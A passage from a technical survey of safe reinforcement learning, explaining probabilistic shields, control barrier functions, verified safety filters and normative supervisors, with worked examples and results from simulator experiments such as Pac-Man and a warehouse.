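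A shield cannot observe the other paths, so it must rely on an assumption about them. Heck and colleagues construct an optimistic shield, based on the assumption that the policy acts as safely as possible everywhere else, and a pessimistic shield, based on the opposite assumption.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total of the risk that the policy has taken unnecessarily. Let V_min(s) be the lowest possible probability of reaching a bad state from s, and let Q_min(s, d) be the same probability if the policy first makes the choice d. For a history h with states s₀ to sₜ and choices d₁ to dₜ, the incurred risk of the next choice dₜ₊₁ is

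irisk(h, dₜ₊₁) = Σ Pr(h|ₖ) · (Q_min(sₖ, dₖ₊₁) − V_min(sₖ)), summed over k = 0, …, t.

Here, h|ₖ is the history up to step k, and Pr(h|ₖ) is its probability given the policy's choices. Each term measures how much riskier a choice was than the safest one, weighted by how likely the agent was to reach that point. The shield accepts a choice if the sum is at most ν − V_min(s₀), the part of the limit left after unavoidable risk. Otherwise it restricts the policy to the safest actions.

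The chain with actions A and B has a risk budget of 0.1. Taking B in S0 uses all of it. Taking B again in S1 would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield blocks it and the total risk stays at 0.1. The optimistic shield works here because no run that avoids the bad state can branch off from the others. It fails in the example with a left and a right state. A reckless choice in either state has an incurred risk of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which equals the budget in this example. The shield accepts both choices, so a policy that is reckless in both states passes with a total risk of 1.

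The pessimistic shield counts how much safer the policy has been than the most dangerous policy possible. With V_max and Q_max for the highest possible probabilities, the incurred safety is

isafety(h, dₜ₊₁) = Σ Pr(h|ₖ) · (V_max(sₖ) − Q_max(sₖ, dₖ₊₁)), summed over k = 0, …, t.

Until this sum reaches V_max(s₀) − ν, the policy may take only the safest actions. On the chain, the most dangerous policy has a risk of about 0.344, so the agent must first accumulate 0.244. Taking A in S0, S1 and S2 adds about 0.073, 0.081 and 0.09, which is just enough, and the shield then allows B in S3. The agent cannot take B earlier, even if it would take B only once. In the example with two sides, the pessimistic shield never allows a reckless choice.

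Saturated shields lie between these two. They are strongly safe, but allowing any further policy would break the limit. In the example with two sides, one saturated shield allows the reckless action only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. A third might let the policy choose it with a probability of up to 0.3 on the left and up to 0.7 on the right. None of them is best, because each allows policies that the others block. Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has a saturated shield, but they do not have an algorithm that computes one in general.

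| Shield | Does every policy stay within the limit? | Does every safe policy pass unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | yes | only if the limit is 0 |
| Relative threshold (δ) | no | no |
| Optimistic | no, but the choices on each single path match those of some safe policy | yes |
| Pessimistic | yes | no, but the shield intervenes only if the choices so far also fit some unsafe policy |
| Saturated | yes | no, but allowing any further policy would break the limit |

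Someone therefore has to decide where the agent may take risks. Heck and colleagues base this decision on what the agent tries to do. Their offline method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the agent's choices. It permits a choice only if even the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield would allow stays within the risk limit. The shield is strongly safe at every stage, and with more data it approaches a saturated shield. The order of the log matters because permissions added early use up risk that later, more useful ones might need.

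The online method works without a log and updates the shield after each episode, so it blocks a new risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode on. Updating mid-episode would be unsafe. In the example with two sides, each run would add permission for the side it takes. Because no run takes both sides, the two permissions would be added separately, without either update accounting for the other, and the policy that is reckless on both sides would pass unchanged.

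### How much the shields allow in experiments

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four models, with three agents and three risk limits for each. One is the slippery corridor. Two are grids in which a drone makes deliveries while avoiding obstacles and other drones. In the fourth, a power manager tries to serve as many requests as possible before the battery runs out. The greedy agent ignores safety, the timid agent learned from rewards that favour safe choices, and the random agent picks every available action with equal probability. Each offline shield used one million logged steps.

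The comparison also includes an additive version of Jansen and colleagues' shield, which uses the difference between an action's risk and the lowest possible risk instead of their ratio. The ratio version is no more permissive than a zero-risk shield on these models, because each model has a zero-risk policy. The following results are for the greedy agent with a limit of 0.2.

| Model | Number of states | Risk without a shield | Classical shield: choices allowed | Additive shield: risk and choices allowed | Offline shield: risk and choices allowed |
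|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 15 | 0.125 | 2% | 0.125, 74% | 0.125, 97% |
| Power management | 797 | 0.479 | 77% | 0.479, about 100% | 0.097, 91% |
| Small drone grid | 1,859 | 0.240 | 21% | 0.240, about 100% | 0.200, 66% |
| Large drone grid | about 87,000 | 0.912 | 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.200, 74% |

The classical shield has zero risk on all four models but blocks most of the greedy agent's choices on three of them. On the large drone grid, the offline shield allows 74% of choices, compared with 16% for the classical shield, and its risk reaches the limit of 0.2. In the corridor, the agent stays within the limit without a shield, so every intervention there is unnecessary.

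On the large drone grid, the additive shield allows more choices than the offline shield and has a lower risk, but nothing guarantees this result. On the small drone grid, it allows almost every choice and the risk exceeds the limit. In power management, it leaves the risk at 0.479, more than twice the limit, and the risk is the same when the limit is 0.05 or 0.01. An engineer could find a threshold that works for a particular model and agent by trial and error, but would have to repeat the search after every change to either.

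The offline shield's advantage shrinks as the limit is lowered. On the large drone grid, it allows 26% of the greedy agent's choices at a limit of 0.05, but no more than the classical shield at 0.01. The advantage also depends on the agent. For the random agent on the small drone grid, the offline shield is no more permissive than the classical one at any of the three limits, probably because a random agent rarely repeats a history, so its next choice is hard to predict from the log. A variant that uses only the current state does better in this case, allowing 81% of choices instead of 72% at a limit of 0.2, but it allows only 16% for the greedy agent on the large drone grid.

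The online shield usually allows slightly less than the offline one, but its risk figures are not fully comparable. Heck and colleagues calculated most risks exactly but estimated those for the online and optimistic shields from simulated runs of 50 steps. In power management, the optimistic shield lets through practically all of the greedy agent's choices, yet its simulated risk is 0.165, compared with an exact risk of 0.479 without a shield. The difference is probably due to the short runs, which miss violations after step 50.

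Computing time was not a problem. The slowest combination, the online shield on the small drone grid, handled about 700 choices per second, compared with 2,700 for the classical shield. A harder requirement is that the designer must know the complete MDP, including all its probabilities. If B fails with probability 0.15 on the real chain instead of 0.1, a shield that allows B once has already broken the limit.

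### Agents that plan their own risk

A different way around the impossibility theorem is to get more information from the agent. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a risk allowance and make it decide in advance how to divide this allowance among the states that may come next. A position in their construction is a pair (s, q) of a state and the current allowance, and the agent starts with q = p, the limit for the whole run. When it chooses an action a, it also assigns an allowance α(s′) to every possible next state s′, subject to two conditions:

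- Σ P(s, a, s′) · α(s′) ≤ q, summed over all s′. The average of the new allowances must not exceed the current one.
- α(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′, where β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from s′. The agent cannot promise to be safer than is possible.

For a bad state, β is 1. If the agent on the chain takes B in S0 with an allowance of 0.1, the bad state uses up 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the allowance for S1 must be 0 and the agent can take only A from then on. If it takes A in S0, it can keep the whole 0.1 for later. In the example with a left and a right state and a limit of 0.5, the agent could assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, which would let it take any risk on the left but none on the right. The shield still observes only one path, but the allowance records how much risk the agent has reserved for the others.

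Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy in this construction that bases its decisions only on the current state and allowance has a total risk of at most p. If β is exact, the best policy in the construction is also the best among all policies that respect the limit. If β is a close approximation, the return is close to the best possible, as long as some policy stays strictly below the limit. The approximation must never be too low. Standard value iteration approaches the lowest achievable risk from below, so stopping it early could void the guarantee. The paper uses interval iteration, a variant that also supplies an upper bound.

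This is consistent with the theorem of Heck and colleagues, which is about shields for arbitrary policies. Here the agent must learn to state its allowances, so the method cannot protect a finished policy that outputs only actions. It also needs a finite MDP and exact knowledge of the dynamics that matter for safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that their agents respected the limits throughout training in six simulated environments, including a version of Pac-Man whose safety model has more than 100,000 states.

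They also write that training involves no constraint violations. The constraint only limits the probability of reaching a bad state, so individual runs can still end in one. With a limit of 0.01 per episode, an agent that trains for 10,000 episodes can reach a bad state 100 times on average without violating the constraint. The same applies to any shield with a limit per run. A designer who cannot accept 100 crashes during training has to set the limit based on the number of episodes.

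### Guarantees that depend on learned estimates

Several recent methods don't require the designer to know the probabilities. *ProSh* (2025) also adds a risk value to each state but works without a model of the environment. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned component called the backup critic, so it is weakest early in training, when the critic has had little experience to learn from and a shield is most useful. The paper suggests that a safety margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy could ensure safety in this phase. Its theoretical results cover mainly deterministic environments.

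*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates the transition probabilities while the agent explores and computes the shield from these estimates. This raises the question of when to recompute the shield and creates a conflict between safety and exploration. A strict early shield keeps the agent away from the states it has the least data on, so the estimates that would justify a more permissive shield improve slowly. But if the early estimates understate the risk, the shield may let the agent exceed the limit.

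Other work uses the term "probabilistic shield" in a different sense. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes a shield that computes how likely each action is to be safe, given logical rules and noisy sensor readings, instead of sorting actions into safe and unsafe ones. This shield does not need a complete model of the environment, but it typically looks only one or a few steps ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends it to options, which are actions that take several steps, such as crossing a junction. A critic learns from the one-step safety values to estimate the probability that the agent will complete the whole option safely. In navigation tasks in a simulated city, training was considerably safer than with the one-step shield, and the agents performed their tasks equally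 well. These results apply only to the tasks tested, and bounding the total risk would also require bounding the critic's error.

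## Other ways to combine symbolic rules with a learned policy

A classical shield depends on a finite game whose positions an algorithm can check one by one. A vehicle's position and speed are real numbers, so an engineer would first have to round them to a grid. A grid with 100 values for each of six variables has 10¹² cells. Könighofer and colleagues write in their 2022 survey that maximally permissive enforcement is also undecidable in general for continuous systems. Engineers therefore usually settle for a smaller set of states that they can prove safe.

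Other researchers have built the rule into the learning process or the reward. These designs can guarantee safety at every step only if each action the policy chooses must still pass a strict check before it is executed.

### Filters for continuous motion

In the Simplex architecture, engineers prove nothing about the complex controller, only about its backup. For a vehicle approaching a wall, the backup could be full braking. The engineers work out the recoverable states, from which the backup is certain to stop the vehicle in time. At every control cycle, a switch checks whether the complex controller's command leads to a recoverable state, and hands control to the backup if it doesn't. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this kind of replacement as

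executed action = a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise.

Here φ(s, a) is 1 if software has verified that action a is safe in state s, and ψ is the failsafe controller. The proof uses the same induction as for a shield to show that a vehicle that starts in a recoverable state moves only to recoverable states.

As with a shield, the model must cover everything that can happen in the real system. Krasowski and colleagues call such a model conformant. They note that designers often weaken the rule so that unavoidable violations caused by others don't count. For example, a stopped robot still obeys the weakened rule if a person walks into it.

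The backup's action may have little to do with what the agent was trying to do. A predictive safety filter stays closer to the agent's choice by planning ahead at every step. *A Predictive Safety Filter for Learning-Based Control of Constrained Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) describes a filter that searches for a sequence of N actions in which the first action is as close as possible to the agent's proposal, every predicted state obeys the constraints, and the last state lies in a terminal set where a known controller can keep the system safe. For the vehicle, the terminal set could be the states in which it is standing still in front of the wall.

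The filter executes only the first action and then plans again. If a safe plan exists at the start and the model's errors stay within known bounds, a plan exists at every later step, because the filter can take the rest of the old plan and append one action of the known controller. The horizon N must also be long enough. A vehicle that travels at 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² needs two seconds to stop, which is four steps of half a second. With a horizon of three steps, the filter would find no plan at this speed, however far away the wall is.

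A control barrier function replaces the plan with a single inequality. Li and Belta (2019), in *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions*, assume that the system follows known equations of the form ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a, so the action a enters linearly. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or positive exactly in the states the system may occupy. The filter then permits an action only if

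dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly h may fall. If the inequality always holds, h at time t is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which never drops below zero.

In the example of the vehicle, let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed, u the acceleration and B the strongest braking. A suitable barrier function is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

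h = d − v²/(2B).

Since d falls at rate v and v changes at rate u, dh/dt = −v − vu/B. Inserting this into the inequality and solving for u gives

u ≤ B(αh/v − 1).

Full braking, u = −B, satisfies this whenever h ≥ 0, so a permitted action is always available to the filter. If the agent proposes an acceleration above the limit, the nearest permitted acceleration is the limit. Suppose B is 5 m/s², α is 1 per second, the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, and the agent proposes accelerating at 2 m/s².

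| Distance to the wall (m) | h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | Executed acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | +5 | +2 |
| 22 | 12 | +1 | +1 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 4 | −3 | −3 |
| 10 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

Simplex would let the agent drive until the last moment and then brake fully, while the barrier function slows the vehicle gradually. The constant α determines how early the slowing begins. At 20 metres, α = 2 would permit the agent's choice, but α = 0.5 would make the vehicle brake at 2.5 m/s².

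With several motors, the filter chooses the permitted combination of actions with the smallest squared distance from the one the policy proposed. This is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. The method does not work for every kind of action, because actions such as "turn left" and "send a message" have no natural distance between them.

The guarantee holds in continuous time, but real controllers update their commands only at intervals. If the vehicle 14 metres from the wall brakes at 3 m/s² and cannot change its acceleration for two seconds, it hits the wall at 4 m/s. An engineer must therefore add a safety margin or choose a short enough interval.

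Finding h is the harder part. It follows from simple physics for one vehicle on a straight road, but there is no general recipe for a drone among moving obstacles. Könighofer and colleagues discuss a method that computes barrier functions automatically, but only affine ones, which have flat boundaries. These are easy to compute but must exclude many harmless states to be safe.

Li and Belta also connect barrier functions to temporal rules. One of their rules forbids visiting regions a and b before region c. An automaton tracks the run, and the barrier function keeps the system out of a and b until the automaton records a visit to c.

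### Guards from a theorem prover

A theorem prover can check a guard that takes the time between decisions into account. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate this with a train that must stop before a point e. Their model uses differential dynamic logic, a language for systems in which software makes decisions at intervals and physics runs continuously in between. The statement to prove has the form

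Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe.

If the train starts in a state that satisfies Init, then Safe holds however often the controller (Ctrl) acts and the physics (Plant) runs until the next decision. The controller may always brake. It may accelerate at rate A only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e,

where x is the train's position and T is the longest possible time between decisions. The first three terms give the position after accelerating for time T, and the last is the braking distance from the speed reached by then.

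For the vehicle at 10 m/s, with A = 2 and B = 5, the guard requires 17.35 metres if the controller decides every half second and 43.6 metres if it decides every two seconds. With half-second decisions, the guard permits acceleration at 20 metres, but the barrier function with α = 1 does not.

The proof uses a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety, and still holds after every round of control and physics. The invariant is x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, which defines the same safe set as in the barrier example. Undecidability is less of an obstacle because a human expert can supply the invariant and any missing proof steps.

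*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) applies such proofs to learning agents through a method called justified speculative control. Software derives two monitors from the proved model. Before each action, the controller monitor checks which choices the proof covers. After each action, the model monitor checks whether the observed motion fits the model's equations. For example, a car that accelerates from 10 m/s at 2 m/s² for one second should cover 11 metres and reach 12 m/s, so the model is wrong if the car covers 13 metres.

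The learner may choose only among the verified actions as long as the observations fit the model. When they don't, it may choose any action, because once the model is wrong, the proof gives no grounds for preferring one action to another. The same reasoning applies to the "paradise" position of a classical shield.

Fulton and Platzer prove that, for any learning algorithm, every state the learner visits is safe if the initial condition holds and the model describes the environment accurately. But the model monitor detects a modeling error only after the error has affected the motion, so it cannot protect the step where the environment first deviates from the model.

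A 2018 experiment tested the method on a simulated cruise control, where a car must follow another without hitting it or losing it. After 100,000 training steps, the learned policies were run from 12,848 starting states.

| Outcome | Ordinary learning | Justified speculative control |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 10,492 | 0 |
| Lost the lead car | 2,284 | 12,375 |
| Followed at a steady distance | 72 | 473 |

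The proof ruled out crashes, but the car braked too often and lost the car it was following from 96% of the starting states. The ordinary learner did even worse at following, so the small number of good runs is probably due more to the simple learning algorithm than to the monitor.

In a second experiment, random disturbances that the model did not include changed the distance between the cars by two units in 5% of cases. The policy trained with monitors for 100,000 steps crashed from 5 starting states, and the ordinary policy crashed from 10,561. A variant rewards the agent for returning to states that fit the model. With disturbances in half of all cases, an agent trained this way crashed from 34 starting states instead of 41, a difference too small to show much.

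Both monitors take quantities such as distance and speed as input, not camera images. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises earlier formal methods for learning only from such handcrafted descriptions. In its approach, the policy uses the full image to pursue reward while formal constraints keep exploration safe. The guarantee also depends on reliably extracting the safety-relevant quantities from the image.

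### Proofs with unknown quantities

Fulton and Platzer's model has to be right from the beginning, so a cautious engineer assumes weak brakes and makes the train slow. Feng and colleagues instead leave some quantities in the proof open and let the agent measure them. In one version of the train, the real acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the command and θ and φ are unknown. The shield uses upper bounds on θ and φ to calculate how much speed the train could gain before the next decision. It also uses a lower bound on θ, because the braking it can count on is B times that lower bound, minus the upper bound on φ.

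Suppose B is 5 m/s² and the initial bounds are that θ is at least 0.7 and φ at most 0.5. These bounds guarantee 3 m/s² of braking, so the shield must allow 16.7 metres to stop from 10 m/s. If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ at most 0.1, the guaranteed braking rises to 4.4 m/s² and the shield needs to allow only 11.4 metres. The proof covers all values of the bounds, so nobody has to repeat it during the run.

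Measurements are noisy, so any bound derived from them may be wrong. The agent starts with a safety budget, the total probability of failure that its operators accept, and every statistical update uses part of it. Averaging n equally weighted measurements shrinks the margin for noise in proportion to 1/√n, so 100 measurements need a tenth of the margin that one needs. When the budget runs out, the bounds stop improving but still apply.

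The agent can learn which measurements to combine and how much of the budget to use for each update. It must make these choices without seeing the measured values, and it must not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle. Otherwise, it could keep only the measurements that happened to suggest strong brakes.

Under these restrictions, Feng and colleagues prove that a whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the initial budget. The proof assumes that the environment is compatible with the specification, meaning that the equations hold for some fixed values of the unknowns, the initial bounds are true, and the noise has the stated distribution. Brakes that fade during the run would violate the first condition, because θ would no longer be constant.

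Feng and colleagues report that shielded agents never crashed in any of their simulations, while unshielded agents crashed between 94 and 987 times on average during training, depending on the task. The simulators satisfied the assumptions by design, so these results confirm that the method works as intended but provide no evidence about real brakes.

The experiments are more informative about the benefit of measuring. In one task, a robot must find a bridge across a river at night, using a lamp that reveals only its surroundings. Without measurement, the robot scored −5.0 and never learned the task. It scored 4.2 with measurement, and an unshielded robot scored 3.9. In an aircraft task, where the agent infers whether an approaching plane follows the standard avoidance rules, it scored 6.6 with measurement and 4.5 without.

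Most of these tasks had a budget of 10⁻⁷ per episode, which adds up to at most 0.001 over 10,000 episodes.

### A shield that changes during training

Proving properties of a neural network usually takes so much computation that repeating the proof after every training step is impractical. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduced REVEL, which updates the shield during training without verifying the network. Its policy combines a network f with a simple symbolic controller g and an invariant φ, which is a set of states that contains all starting states and no unsafe ones, and that g never leads out of. In state s, the policy executes f(s) if every state that could result is in φ, and g(s) otherwise.

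Training repeats three steps:

1. Lift: a network learns to imitate the current symbolic controller g.
2. Update: ordinary gradient steps improve the network, while g and φ stay as they are.
3. Project: the algorithm looks for a new symbolic controller that imitates the improved policy and comes with its own proof and invariant.

The second step cannot make the policy unsafe, because safety depends only on g and φ. In the example of the vehicle and the wall, the first symbolic controller might start braking 60 metres away. The network then learns to act better within the limits this sets, and the next symbolic controller may brake later and have a larger invariant. The shield can therefore become less restrictive where that helps the learner.

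In the implementation, g divides the state space into regions and uses a linear formula in each. The projection step splits a region in two and fits a new formula to each half. To verify the result, software computes a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some others. If this set contains no unsafe state, no real run can reach one.

Every policy during training is therefore safe, provided that the designer supplies a formula for the worst-case behaviour of the environment and an initial controller with a proof. Anderson and colleagues also prove a bound on the average cost of the symbolic controllers over T rounds, compared with the best one. The excess is of the order

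σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ,

where σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, ε the error of the projection step, β the sampling bias, L how sharply the gradient of the cost can change, and ζ the probability that g has to step in. More rounds reduce only the 1/T part. The term with ζ remains because the network learns nothing useful while g is acting. This bound assumes that cost is a convex function of the policy, which is a considerable simplification, but the safety guarantee doesn't depend on it.

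In 2020 tests on ten control problems, REVEL kept exploration safe in many cases where a standard constrained optimisation method did not. It also found some policies that outperformed those learned behind a fixed shield.

### When the rule becomes soft

A probabilistic logic shield has no backup controller and no strict cutoff. It changes the probabilities with which the policy picks its actions. Wen-Chi Yang and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, multiply each action's probability by the probability that the action is safe, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

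π⁺(a|s) = P(safe|s, a) · π(a|s) / P_π(safe|s).

The denominator is the probability that the original policy π picks a safe action in state s. In their example, a car's sensors indicate an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, on the left with 0.2 and on the right with 0.5. Accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The following table assumes that steering towards an obstacle always causes a crash, and that braking and doing nothing never do.

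| Action | Original probability | Probability of being safe | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Steer right | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Steer left | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1 | 0.19 |

The probability of a safe action rises from 0.52 to 0.68. Yang and colleagues prove that the change never makes a policy less safe at a given step. If X is the safety probability of an action drawn from the original policy, the original policy is safe with probability E[X] and the new one with probability E[X²]/E[X]. The new probability is at least as large because E[X²] is never smaller than E[X]².

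The advantage over a strict shield is in training. If a shield only rejects actions, a learner that updates its original policy is adjusting a different policy from the one that acts, and may settle on a poor solution. The formula above is differentiable, so software can calculate how a small change in the network affects the final action probabilities. The learner can therefore optimise the shielded policy directly and learn from actions that a strict shield would have rejected.

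Yang and colleagues add a penalty of −log P(safe) because a dangerous action that the shield lets through may earn a high reward, and the learner would then choose it more often. Their proof of convergence to an optimal policy assumes perfect safety information in all states, so it doesn't cover the noisy sensors that motivate the method.

This approach loses the guarantee that a dangerous action never happens. The car in the example still accelerates 27% of the time. If every action is equally dangerous, the formula changes nothing, whereas a classical shield is meant to keep the car out of such a state. Small risks also accumulate over a run. All these figures are the rule program's estimates, so if the perception network misses an obstacle, the formula treats accelerating as safe.

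When every safety probability is 0 or 1 and at least one action is safe, the formula removes the unsafe actions, but it still covers only the next few steps. Ascari and colleagues extended the method to longer actions and tested it with correct rules and noise-free sensors. On one map, an agent that learned its safety estimates during training committed 87% fewer violations than the same kind of agent without a shield. With estimates learned beforehand, violations were close to zero, though a strict shield with an accurate model would have allowed none.

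### Norms instead of collisions

Rules of conduct often have exceptions and may conflict. For example, a car must not enter the bus lane, but it must make way for an ambulance, and on a narrow street it may not be able to do both. Deontic logic describes obligations, prohibitions and permissions. In defeasible deontic logic, a higher-priority rule can override another, so a designer can add the ambulance rule without rewriting the bus-lane rule.

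Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a filter on this logic. At every step, the supervisor translates the situation and the available actions into logical facts. A theorem prover determines which actions comply with the norms, and the agent chooses the one it estimates to be best.

They demonstrated it on a "vegan" Pac-Man, who may not eat ghosts even though eating them earns points. The game's only actions are moves in different directions, so the norms include definitions of which moves count as eating a ghost. For example, moving north counts if a vulnerable ghost is directly to the north. These definitions serve the same purpose as a shield's labelling, and if one is missing, the ban doesn't cover that case.

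Sometimes every available action breaks some norm, for instance because ghosts are closing in from both sides. A classical shield is supposed to prevent such situations by planning ahead, but if one occurs anyway, it has no action to permit. The supervisor instead scores each action by how far it complies with the norms and lets the agent choose among those that comply most. The agent can keep acting, but the result depends on the scoring. If the score counts broken norms, writing one duty as two norms doubles its weight.

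The supervisor guarantees only that Pac-Man picks a compliant action whenever one is available. It doesn't compute a winning region, so it may let him walk into a corridor where he will later have to eat a ghost.

A restraining bolt instead gives the agent extra reward when a run satisfies a temporal rule. The bolt has its own sensors and an automaton for the rule. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, named it after the devices that control droids in Star Wars. In one of their examples, a robot serving drinks at a party must not give alcohol to minors. The bolt detects the guests' ages, which the robot's own description of the world doesn't have to include.

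De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the combined task with ordinary reinforcement learning if it observes its own state and the automaton's state. The best policy maximises the sum of the original reward and the bolt's reward. As with other kinds of reward shaping, that policy may still break the rule if doing so gives a higher total reward, and nothing stops the agent from breaking the rule during training.

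On the other hand, an agent that learns from reward can plan ahead. If entering the corridor usually leads to a penalty later, Pac-Man can learn to stay out of it. A designer could combine the two methods, using the bolt to train the agent to avoid conflicts between norms and the supervisor to filter its actions.

### The designs compared

The guarantees in the following table hold only if the information in the last column is correct.

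| Design | Place of the rule | Guarantee | What must be known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Switch after the policy | No violation | A verified backup, its recoverable states and a conformant model |
| Predictive safety filter | Planner after the policy | No violation | A model with bounded errors and a safe terminal set |
| Control barrier function | Inequality after the policy | No violation if control is continuous | Equations in which the action enters linearly, and a suitable function h |
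| Justified speculative control | List of verified actions before the choice | No violation while the model is accurate | A proved model of controller and physics |
| Adaptive shield of Feng and colleagues | Guard after the policy, with measured bounds | Violation probability of at most ε per run | A proved model with open quantities, initial bounds and the noise distribution |
| REVEL | Check after the network, updated during training | No violation by any policy during training | Worst-case dynamics and a first verified controller |
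| Probabilistic logic shield | Action probabilities inside the policy | No less safe at any step than the original policy, by the program's own estimate | Safety rules and the probabilities of the facts they use |
| Normative supervisor | Filter before the choice | A compliant action whenever one is available | Norms, their priorities and definitions of the actions |
| Restraining bolt | Reward | None for a single run | A temporal rule, sensors for it and a sufficiently large reward |

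## Simulator experiments with a known model

If the model is correct, the proofs establish whether a shielded agent can break its rule, but not how quickly it learns its task or how well it eventually performs. Researchers have studied these questions mainly in simulators with known dynamics. Shielded agents usually learn faster there than unshielded ones, but the gain varies between tasks, and a shield that permits no risk can lower the final reward.

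### The founding experiments

In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues tried shields in five small simulated environments.

| Environment | Rules | Time to compute the shield | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid | No crashes into walls; at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds | Faster |
| 15 × 9 grid | No crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | Faster, but most versions missed the best path |
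| Car driving around a block | No crashes into walls | 2 seconds | Faster |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out; don't surface without divers while there is enough oxygen | Not reported | None |
| Water tank | Never overflow or run dry; keep each valve setting for three seconds | Under 1 second | Faster, with the same final result |

In the grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. Only unshielded robots ended up with negative rewards. In the car simulation, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end.

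The robots in the grids learned faster partly because, when the shield rejected an action, they updated their estimates for both that action and the one executed instead. A robot that submits a ranking of three actions can update four estimates in a single step if the shield rejects all three and picks a fourth. The car probably benefited because each crash forces a restart, so a car that never crashes gets longer stretches of practice.

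In the larger grid, where the opponent circles the centre, the only shielded robot to find the best path ranked three actions and received no penalty when the shield rejected one. Robots that proposed a single action, or that received penalties, settled on worse paths. Penalties probably taught the robots to avoid the area around the opponent altogether, even when they could pass safely. A robot that proposes only one action also cannot influence which action replaces it.

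The shield contains a model that the unshielded agents don't have, which gives the shielded agents an advantage in the comparison. An unshielded robot with large penalties for unsafe actions is a somewhat fairer comparison, since it has a strong incentive to be safe. In the smaller grid, this robot never reached the maximum reward, though both the shielded robot and an ordinary unshielded one did.

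In Seaquest, the shield prevented violations but did not change the score. The two rules only concern when the submarine surfaces, and the score probably depends more on dodging and destroying other objects. In the water tank, all agents found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. Alshiekh and colleagues concluded that shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in all their tests. In later experiments with stricter shields, shielded agents sometimes did worse.

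### Pac-Man and the warehouse

Three years later, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) tested a relative-threshold shield on much larger problems. In Pac-Man, the agent earns 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost catches it. In a warehouse problem, a forklift collects packages and must not collide with other forklifts in narrow corridors.

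A model of the whole Pac-Man game would be far too large. Each dot is either present or gone, so 100 dots alone have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. But dots don't affect whether a ghost catches Pac-Man, so Jansen and colleagues leave them out of the shield's model. For the classic maze, this cuts the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹². They also calculate the risk only ten steps ahead, and separately for each ghost. If one ghost catches Pac-Man with probability 0.1 and another, independently, with probability 0.2, the combined risk is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28.

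The following results are averages over 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Score without and with the shield | Games won without and with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | −360, 535 | 4%, 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | −196, 254 | 4%, 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 61 minutes | −221, −41 | 1%, 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | −129, 340 | 0%, 0% |

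The shield raised the score in every maze, but Pac-Man still never won in the largest one. The ten-step horizon was too short to keep him from being surrounded by three or four ghosts, and a longer one would have taken even more computing time.

In the warehouse, Jansen and colleagues shielded only the crossings closest to the exit, where traffic is heaviest. The forklift completed its task in 16% of runs without a shield, 31% with two shielded crossings, 59% with four and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight made little difference, so an engineer can save much of the computation by finding where the dangerous decisions occur and shielding only those places.

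The paper's abstract claims that shielded agents need orders of magnitude fewer training episodes, but the scores above don't measure this. They compare both agents over the same 300 games, which shows a large head start but not how many games the unshielded agent would need to catch up. The learner was also very simple. It used only three features, such as whether a ghost was one step away, and a more capable unshielded learner might have narrowed the gap.

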